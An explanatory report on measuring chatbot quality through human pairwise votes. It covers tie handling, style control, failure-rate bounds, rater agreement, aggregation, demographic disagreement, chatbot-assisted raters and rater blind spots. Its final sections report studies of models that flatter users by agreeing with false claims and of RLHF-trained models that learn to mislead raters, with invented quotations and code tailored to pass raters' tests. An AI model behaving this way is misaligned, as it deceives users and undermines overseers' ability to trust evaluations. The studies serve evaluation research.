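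Chatbot Arena counts each tie as one win and one loss and every other vote twice, which is equivalent to giving each model half a win for a tie. Huang, Wang and colleagues also gave each model half a win when a visitor voted that both were bad, which happened in 129 of the 1,291 votes they accepted in the first round. Under this rule, two models that are always equally good get the same result as two that are always equally dangerous, so a safety evaluation also needs a separate count of "both bad" votes.

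A fuller approach predicts ties as well as wins. The Rao–Kupper model, which Ameli and colleagues describe, assumes that raters call a tie when the gap between two responses is too small for them to notice. The probability of a win becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}$$

where $\nu$ is at least 1 and grows as raters become more willing to call a tie. On Chatbot Arena data, this model and a similar one predicted ties with errors of more than 10%, because they assume that raters are equally ready to call a tie for every pair of equally matched models. Letting this vary between pairs made the errors about a hundred times smaller. For a comparison of two snapshots, reporting wins, ties and losses separately is simpler and gives the reader all the information.

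Circular preferences are a deeper problem because no set of strengths can reproduce them. Raters may prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. Suppose the models' responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; C, A, B for clarity; and B, C, A for brevity. If raters choose whichever response is better on at least two of these qualities, A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

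If each model in this circle won 60% of its comparisons against the next, and each pair was compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength. It would predict a 50% win rate for every pair, so the ranking would not show the clear preference within each one.

Many apparent cycles are noise. If three models are equally good and raters compare each pair an odd number of times, the majority preferences will form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a way to remove cycles from automated judgements. It assumes that most cycles are noise and states that the method fails when the preferences are genuinely circular. More flexible models can represent real cycles, but Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no such model can have a concave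 likelihood, the property that lets a computer reliably find the best fit to the Bradley–Terry model. The practical solution is to print the table of head-to-head win rates beside the ranking and look for pairs where the two disagree by more than chance would explain.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

People tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. In the RSI Arena experiment, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. A developer may want to know how much of a 58% win rate comes from the advice itself rather than from length and formatting.

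Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a correction that they call style control. They add the difference in style between the two responses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

$L$ is the length of a response in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens count much more when the responses have 20 and 40 tokens ($|z| = 0.33$) than when they have 500 and 520 ($|z| = 0.02$). Headers, bold type and lists each get their own term of the same form. The same votes give estimates of both the strengths and the style coefficient $\gamma$. Each model's adjusted strength then estimates how it would do if all the responses had the same style.

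Li and colleagues found that length mattered most on Chatbot Arena. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a response with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and other formatting. If the new model in the medication example used that much more bold type than its predecessor, and the French figure applied to these raters, adjusting for bold type would lower the odds from 1.38 to 1.16 and the win rate from 58% to 54%. With 200 comparisons, chance could easily produce a 54% win rate even if raters had no preference between the models.

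The adjustment is right only if style and quality are separate. In the warfarin example, the better response is longer because it includes a warning and an alternative, so controlling for length would remove some of the credit for the warning. Li and colleagues acknowledged that length may correlate with quality in ways their analysis did not account for, and hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of style.

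The formula also assumes that style has the same effect everywhere. In the French data, bold type raised the odds of being chosen by about 30% when the user voted after a single question and by 7% in longer conversations. The estimated increase also fell from about 20% to 11% when the researchers added length and vocabulary to the regression, because these features usually appear together and the effect is split among them.

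In a small evaluation, if one of two models always writes about twice as much as the other, $z$ is nearly the same in every comparison, and it's impossible to tell from the votes whether raters like the model or the length. Large leaderboards avoid this problem because they include many models with different styles, and because each model's responses vary. A developer with two snapshots would do better to edit some responses so that only the length or formatting changes, and ask raters to compare the versions.

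There is little evidence that adjusted rankings are more accurate. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th in the French ranking. Yet Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with each of the seven independent capability tests they could check, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), automated judges compared answers to questions with known solutions, and correcting for style barely changed the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions, which seems right. If a safety result holds in only one of them, the developer should read the responses before drawing a conclusion.

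### Rare failures

A win rate gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose that in four of its 84 losses, the new model told someone on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, while the old model never did. If the developer fixed those four answers and they won, the win rate would rise from 58% to only 60%. It would rise just as much if four slightly clumsy answers were improved enough to win.

Counting failures separately helps, but 200 comparisons contain too few failures to show which model fails more often. If both models were equally prone to this mistake, all four cases would come from the same model one time in eight, so the count alone doesn't show that the new one is worse. The developer still has good reason to fix the fault, because even one dangerous answer shows that the model can give one.

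Finding no failures is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so a model that fails once in every hundred conversations would still pass 300 trials without a single failure about 5% of the time. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would need about 30,000 clean trials, and a product with a million conversations a day could still produce up to a hundred failures daily.

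The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that raters notice every failure. If raters miss half the failures, 300 trials with none reported are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. Choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures makes them easier to find, but the measured rate then applies to those prompts and not to ordinary conversations.

The RSI Arena experiment shows how separate voter ratings and safety scores can be. After the agents received the votes, eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's chatbot in the style-adjusted ratings. The agents' instructions included nothing about safety. On StrongREJECT, a test of 313 harmful requests, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash saw its score for harmful help rise from 2.6 to 24.5. Huang, Wang and colleagues found this because they ran the safety test as well as the vote. Ratings of ordinary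 conversations could not have revealed it, because such conversations don't test how a model responds to harmful requests.

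## Why raters disagree and how bad answers are kept out

Two people shown the same pair of responses often choose differently. One may have clicked without reading, or may not know enough about medicine to see that an answer is dangerous. Or both may have read carefully but want different things from a chatbot. A developer needs to remove the careless votes and keep the honest differences of opinion, but the two look the same in the results.

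### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people who toss a coin over every pair will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, and each picks response A half the time. By chance they would both pick A on a quarter of the pairs and both pick B on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and

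$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fairly good raters can have a kappa as low as 0.46. If every pair has a right answer, and two raters each pick it with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, kappa is $(2q-1)^2$. A kappa of 0.46 then means each rater is right about 84% of the time.

Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each label 90% of conversations safe would agree on 82% of them by chance, so they need raw agreement of about 90% to reach the same kappa of 0.46.

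In comparative rating, kappa also depends on how the developer records the votes. Suppose the new model wins 90% of them and two raters agree on 85% of pairs. If the developer records each vote as "new model" or "old model", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.17, because the raters hardly agree about which questions the old model answered better. If the developer records them as "left" or "right", with the order randomised, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70, because the raters' shared preference for the new model now counts as agreement beyond chance.

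Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pairs of raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example these are 27% and 50%, so alpha is also 0.46. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) explains that alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, items and answer options. On a five-point scale, one version of alpha also treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

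### How often raters agree in practice

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of two chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Three people rated each of 90 pairs for overall similarity. The next day they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the responses say) and form (how they are written). Each person also saw three pairs a second time in each round, with the responses swapped.

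| Judgement | Krippendorff's alpha | Two raters within one point | Same rating on a repeated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.606 | 84.1% | 18 of 24 |
| Meaning | 0.329 | 81.5% | 19 of 24 |
| Overall | 0.373 | 78.1% | 16 of 24 |

Alpha for meaning is little more than half that for form, even though raters came within a point of each other almost equally often on both. This can happen when ratings cluster on part of the scale, because then even ratings paired at random are usually close.

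The last column suggests that each rater was applying a fairly steady idea of what counts as "the same meaning", rather than answering at random, and that this idea differed from person to person. But there were only 24 repeats for each judgement, and some raters may have remembered their earlier answer. They were also judging similarity, so the figures don't show how well people would agree about which response is safer.

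Agreement was about as low in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), a paper from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Five people compared a model's next line in a conversation with one by a professional script writer and judged the model's line on content, style and whether it was reasonable. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. They agreed most when the line was a random one or a rewording of the writer's own.

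In a pilot, the researchers asked people which of two lines was more reasonable. People struggled to choose when both made sense, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question.

Two snapshots of one model will produce many pairs like that. Suppose half the pairs contain a clear difference and raters agree on 95% of them, while the other half contain none, so raters agree on only 50%. Overall agreement is then 72.5%, almost the same as in the first example, even though the raters are excellent. A developer who sees a low kappa should check whether the responses differ enough to judge before blaming the raters.

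### Combining the votes

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023). The simplest way to combine their votes is to take the majority. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

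With five such raters it is right 90% of the time.

This gain depends on raters making their mistakes independently. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as each rater alone. Even partly shared mistakes remove much of the gain. Suppose that in one pair out of five, the worse response makes a false claim so convincing that every rater believes it and chooses that response, and that each rater is right on 94% of the other pairs. Each rater is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters could not raise that above 80%.

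These raters would also look far more reliable, agreeing with each other on 91% of pairs, compared with 63% for the independent raters. Their kappa would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy when raters can all make the same honest mistake.

A majority vote also ignores differences in skill. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best rater alone. The difficulty is finding out who that is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the answers and each rater's error rates together:

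1. Take the majority answer for each pair as a first guess.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these answers to estimate how often that rater picks the left response when the right one is better, and the other way round.
3. Work out the most probable answer for each pair again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the example, the best rater's vote gets a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ and each of the others gets $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4$, so the best rater outvotes the other two. Because the method keeps a separate error rate for each side, it can also correct for a rater who tends to pick the answer on the left.

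The method needs many votes from each person. A rater who is right 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight of ten pairs right, so ten pairs are too few to separate good raters from mediocre ones. The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When most of them believe the same convincing but false claim, the first guess is wrong, and the few who spotted the error look unreliable, so their votes count for less.

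### Noise or a real difference of view

Dawid and Skene's method makes sense only when a question has one right answer. The warfarin question does, so a split vote means that some raters lack the knowledge, and a pharmacist can settle it. Other safety questions have no expert who can say which answer is right.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

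With the usual three raters, the verdict would depend heavily on who was on the panel. If the raters were drawn at random from people with these views, a majority would choose "unsafe" 78% of the time on a panel of three Black raters, but only 30% of the time on a panel of three White raters. Either way, the developer would see only the final label, which would hide the split.

The example comes from DICES, a collection of safety ratings that Google researchers and colleagues designed to study such disagreements. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers in conversations of up to five turns. For one part of the collection, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation,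 politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question counted as a vote for "unsafe". A separate group of 173 raters in the United States and India judged another 990 conversations.

One conversation doesn't prove that groups differ in general. Homan and colleagues analysed ratings from 252 people across both parts and found no clear effect of race alone or gender alone once they held other characteristics constant, but the combination of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. The result for East Asian women is based on few people, since the data included only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together.

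Prabhakaran and colleagues offer a general way to separate group views from noise. They divide how much a group's members agree with one another by how much they agree with everyone else. If a task is confusing, both levels of agreement are low and the ratio is close to 1. If women agree with one another more than they agree with men, the ratio for women is above 1. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and check how often a random group produces a ratio as extreme. Using this method, they found systematic disagreements along demographic lines in both DICES and a collection of social media posts.

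The DICES crowd also disagreed with experts. Google's in-house safety specialists, who write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts 
labelled 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The votes alone can't show whether the experts recognised policy violations that ordinary people don't know about or the company's policy is stricter than most people want. But a developer that relied on the majority would have passed about 105 conversations that its own specialists considered unsafe.

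Preferences between models vary too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 further studies in other countries so that each region had a similar number of participants. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people. They talked with 21 models about topics they chose, including controversial ones, and rated the responses on a slider without guidelines about what makes a good answer.

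Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They were divided on whether it should reflect their own values: scores varied widely, with an average of 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall ranks, one Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa, a Llama model fell seven among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among Americans.

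Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, chance alone spread the support fairly evenly over the ten leading models. People in different regions may also have asked about different things. The researchers therefore looked at groups of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked. Individual preferences still differed on these prompts.

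They also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everybody. Panels of 100 White Americans made better choices for the American sample as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off. The average rating can therefore go up while a minority gets a model that suits it less. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside up to three others.

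The wording of the question affects how much raters disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images twice, once for how harmful they found each image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Ethnic groups differed significantly on the first question, and the gaps between demographic groups were narrower on the second. A developer's guidelines should therefore state whose reaction the rater is judging.

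*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that majority votes can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm, and recommends keeping the disagreement in the data where appropriate. For the lynching example, this would mean reporting the 61 out of 104 and the split between groups. An evaluation with three votes per pair can't report that split for each question, but it can record who rated what and compare groups across the whole set. With 200 independent ratings from each of two groups, a win-rate difference of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

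### Screening and check items

Quality control usually begins before the real task. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those from five AI models, using raters hired on Prolific. Applicants needed an approval rate of at least 85% on earlier tasks, an undergraduate education and a high level of the relevant language. They then scored summaries of 20 sample texts that an expert in the field had already scored. Only those whose scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on each of the four qualities being rated could continue, and 167 of the 787 applicants passed.

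Such a test keeps out people who can't do the task or don't try, but it can't show whether someone will still be careful three hours later. It also selects people who think like the expert, and here one specialist set the standard for each type of text. Selecting people this way is reasonable when they will check whether a summary is faithful to its source. If Google had used such a test for DICES, with its specialists' labels as the standard, it might have excluded many of the people whose views it wanted to study.

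The developer can mix test pairs with known answers into the task, such as a pair in which one response recommends a lethal dose. Someone who clicks at random has a 3% chance of getting five of these right. But test pairs have to be obvious to be fair, so they don't catch raters who notice a lethal dose but guess on subtler pairs. Regular workers may also learn to recognise the test pairs.

Repeated items show whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Liu and colleagues duplicated 5% of their samples to check this. When repeating a comparison, the developer should swap the positions of the two responses, as Qiu and colleagues did, because a rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves. A rater who clicks at random still has a 50% chance of passing each repeat. Repeats also miss anyone who has misunderstood the instructions and applies the same wrong rule every time.

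An identical-response item shows the same text on both sides. Qiu and colleagues' raters gave these items the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements, and 4 out of 5 in the other two. In a preference task, the correct answer is a tie. If the design doesn't allow ties, no single answer is wrong, but choices across all raters should split evenly between left and right, so an uneven split reveals a position bias in the group. Identical-response items catch raters who aren't reading at all, but give the developer very little information about the others.

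Researchers can check timing and answer patterns without adding extra items to the task. The median DICES rater took 120 seconds per conversation, and Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. They also looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. These signals can be misleading, since some people read fast and others leave the page open while doing something else.

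After these checks, the researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters. According to the published counts, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters. The men may have been less careful, but whatever the reason, the filter changed the make-up of a group that the researchers had chosen for its balance. A developer should therefore compare the raters it removes with those it keeps.

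### Filtering on agreement

Liu and colleagues also monitored agreement during the work by calculating alpha after every 20 completed samples, and they sent reminders about the guidelines whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose scores had a correlation below 0.60 with the other raters' scores. The final values of alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the type of text and the quality being rated, and were far above those that Qiu and colleagues found for meaning.

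Live monitoring can catch problems that screening can't, such as a rater who gets tired or a guideline that raters interpret differently. A sudden fall in alpha on one batch can alert the developer to a badly written question before it pays for the other batches. But Liu and colleagues calculated their final figures after removing the raters who disagreed most, so their high alpha is partly a result of those removals.

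Filtering out raters who often disagree with the others could remove an entire point of view from a safety evaluation. Suppose ten people compare a cautious model's answers with a more detailed model's. Seven always prefer the cautious answer, and three always prefer the detailed one because they think adults should get full information. Any two of these raters agree 53% of the time on average. The three agree with one another but never with the majority, so the filter would remove them. Agreement then rises to 100%, and the cautious model's win rate rises from 70% to 100%. That result is wrong despite the perfect agreement, and the three people removed may lose paid work for answering honestly.

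Reminders can have a similar effect without anyone leaving. A rater who hears that the group's agreement is too low may start to guess what the others will choose. The votes are then no longer independent, which reduces the gain from a majority vote and makes the usual margin of error unreliable.

Homan and colleagues used disagreement more cautiously. They flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked at an unusual speed. They then inspected each person's answers by hand and removed only the 31 whose behaviour still looked suspicious. This takes longer, and the inspector still has to judge whether an unusual set of answers is sincere.

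It helps to judge raters only on questions with settled answers. A rater who correctly identifies the lethal dose in five out of five test questions is clearly paying attention, so the developer has little reason to discard their votes on contested questions. Developers should also finalize the exclusion rules before anyone knows which model is winning, because it's easy to find reasons to remove inconvenient raters afterwards. Publishing the win rate with and without the excluded raters would show how much the exclusions change the result.

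### When a chatbot does the rating

All these checks are meant to catch careless people, but a person may also have AI do the work. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that crowd workers were using chatbots to do their tasks, and Westwood showed in 2025 that AI agents could pass the checks in online surveys. In 2026, Cox reported that contractors who helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

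A chatbot easily recognises a lethal dose, can tell when two texts are identical, and usually gives the same answer to a repeated question. An automated agent can wait two minutes before clicking. Comparative rating is especially vulnerable to automation because the worker submits only a click, which leaves no text to examine for signs of machine writing. Asking for a written reason produces some text, but a chatbot can write that too.

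Monitoring agreement makes the problem of workers using chatbots worse. Two workers who paste every pair into the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly, so they look like the best raters. Dawid and Skene's method would probably give them extra weight, and a filter on agreement might remove honest workers who disagree with them. If 30% of workers use the same chatbot, its answers will make up at least two of the three votes, and therefore the majority, on 22% of pairs.

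Researchers often set rules against using AI to do the work. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting answers written by a language model. Liu and colleagues banned AI tools for 81 workers who wrote new summaries to be compared with the models' summaries. These rules deter people who want to be honest, but they don't reveal who is breaking them.

A developer can check whether workers are copying a chatbot's choices by giving the same pairs to the most popular chatbots. This works best on pairs that usually split people evenly, because on easy pairs workers will match the chatbot just by choosing the right answer. Someone who chooses independently should match it on about 25 out of 50 evenly split pairs, and would match it on 40 or more less than once in ten thousand times. Even a match that close doesn't prove cheating, because a worker who always prefers longer answers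 will often match a chatbot that also tends to choose them. A close match is therefore better treated as a reason to talk to the worker than as grounds for dismissal.

Researchers can also have a second group rate some of the pairs under supervision, in an office or on a video call, and compare the two groups' win rates. With 200 judgements in each group, this would expose widespread copying but not a handful of cheats. Supervised judgements also cost much more, and people may choose differently when someone is watching.

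Machine-made answers also do damage in training data, but developers sometimes want them there, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI. In an evaluation, the developer pays people to get an opinion that doesn't come from a model. If the workers use chatbots, the developer gets a second automated judge instead, without knowing which model it is or what instructions it received.

The hidden model may be one of those under test. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour text that resembles their own, so when they used five models as judges, they left out each model's scores for its own summaries. A developer can't make that correction without knowing that a model was involved.

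Contaminated votes can also make an automated judge look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose the judge agrees with real people on 70% of pairs and with a popular chatbot on 95%. If 30% of the "human" votes come from that chatbot, the measured agreement between the judge and the crowd is

$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.95 \approx 0.78$$

The developer might take the extra eight points as a reason to rely more on the judge and hire fewer people to check it.

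## What careful raters still get wrong

After a developer removes the careless workers and the chatbots, the remaining raters read both answers and try to choose the better one. They still make mistakes, often the same ones.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 people on Prolific whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. The raters could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, it would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall mostly suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences, though part of it may come from the researchers counting tied votes as "inaccurate".

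A rater who has a few minutes can quickly see how long an answer is, how well it reads and how sure it sounds, but checking whether it is true takes longer. The same goes for code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* includes a program that should open files only in one approved folder. It checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, which looks sensible, but a user can get around this by giving another folder a name that starts the same way.

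Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing on the screen shows that a warning is missing. Comparative rating helps if only one answer includes the warning, but if both leave it out, the rater has to know that it belongs there.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what raters notice. One group of Prolific workers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

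The workers were paying attention. When the researchers planted texts that answered a different prompt, workers rated them below the other text on the screen more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the planted texts as containing more factual errors, although the same models had written them and the mismatch with the prompt didn't make them less true. The researchers suspected that workers formed a general impression first and let it affect their answers to the specific questions.

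In a second experiment, researchers used hidden instructions to make the models sound either authoritative or cautious. Workers judged 1,500 of the texts, and the researchers carefully labelled a sample of 300 themselves. Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for authoritative texts than for cautious ones, so a confident tone seems to have made errors harder to spot. The researchers knew what they were testing, which makes their labels an imperfect standard.

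Texts that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The models in this experiment, such as Llama 2, are old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to notice, but the experiment can't show that.

### Length and lists

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites figures showing that people chose the longer answer about 57% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The preference was much stronger in the RSI Arena experiment, at 72%. Neither figure shows whether people like length itself, since longer answers often contain more information.

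In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to separate the effects of style and content. They used a language model to add one feature at a time to answers: padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), though they mostly preferred lists. So raters don't reward every stylistic feature, and some of the appeal of long answers in ordinary votes probably comes from their content.

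People may also take shortcuts that such experiments don't capture. *compar:IA* (2026), by the team behind the French voting site, lists several possibilities, including a preference for emojis or faster models, and voting without reading both answers carefully. Raters may also give too much weight to the opening of an answer. A developer can reduce some of these effects by paying for enough reading time and showing both answers at once, and can adjust statistically for length and formatting.

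### Answers that agree with the user

A model is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that raters had rewarded sycophancy in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Raters favored truthful responses, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the features with the strongest effects. No feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

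The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of responses, one explaining the mistake and the other agreeing with it. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was severe because each sycophantic response was the one a reward model scored as most convincing out of 4,096 attempts.

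Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreeable responses is weaker and more uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade how valid each user's claim was and how strongly each response endorsed it. When two responses differed in how agreeable they were, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's 2022 data and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a newer collection of choices by people in five countries. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

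In some datasets, raters favored the more agreeable response even when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points. The difference was only 3 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable response lost slightly more often than it won.

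One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people read an opinion that a language model had written, then chose between a plain reply and a flattering one. They chose the flattering reply about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Flattery probably works best on the person it is aimed at. If so, crowd workers who read other people's conversations are more likely to notice it than the users are, but their choices may not predict which model users will like.

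### Models that learn to convince raters

A model trained on people's choices may learn to exploit whatever raters fail to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the story. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

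The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model built either from judgements of similar arguments or from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
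|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but raters approved their outputs more often. The raters tried at least as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained story model made up more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the official ones.

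Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, but their paper doesn't mention it.

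Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they shortened the stories again, the new model learned very little, but the original effect didn't return. They didn't repeat the other two kinds of training or the tests with people. They consider the general danger real but think the original experiment exaggerated it.

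The criticism mainly concerns how the models became misleading. The human results still show that attentive people with three minutes can accept most of the wrong answers they see if the arguments are convincing enough. Even before the training, readers were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

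### When experts choose differently

In the experiment on tone, crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Hosking and colleagues noted that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A crowd can miss many errors and still rank two models correctly. Suppose model X makes a factual error in 20% of its answers and model Y in 15%. If workers notice 40% of each model's errors, they will report error rates of 8% and 6%. The order is right, but the developer would need nearly three times as many answers to confirm the difference as if workers noticed every error. But if X sounds confident and Y hesitant, workers might notice 40% of X's errors and 80% of Y's. They would then report 8% and 12%, and wrongly rank X as the more accurate model.

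Expert judgement is most valuable when the models differ in tone as well as accuracy. Two snapshots of the same model may sound alike unless the training between them changed the style. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that training on human preferences can do this. Llama 2, which was trained this way, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, though the models also differed in other ways.

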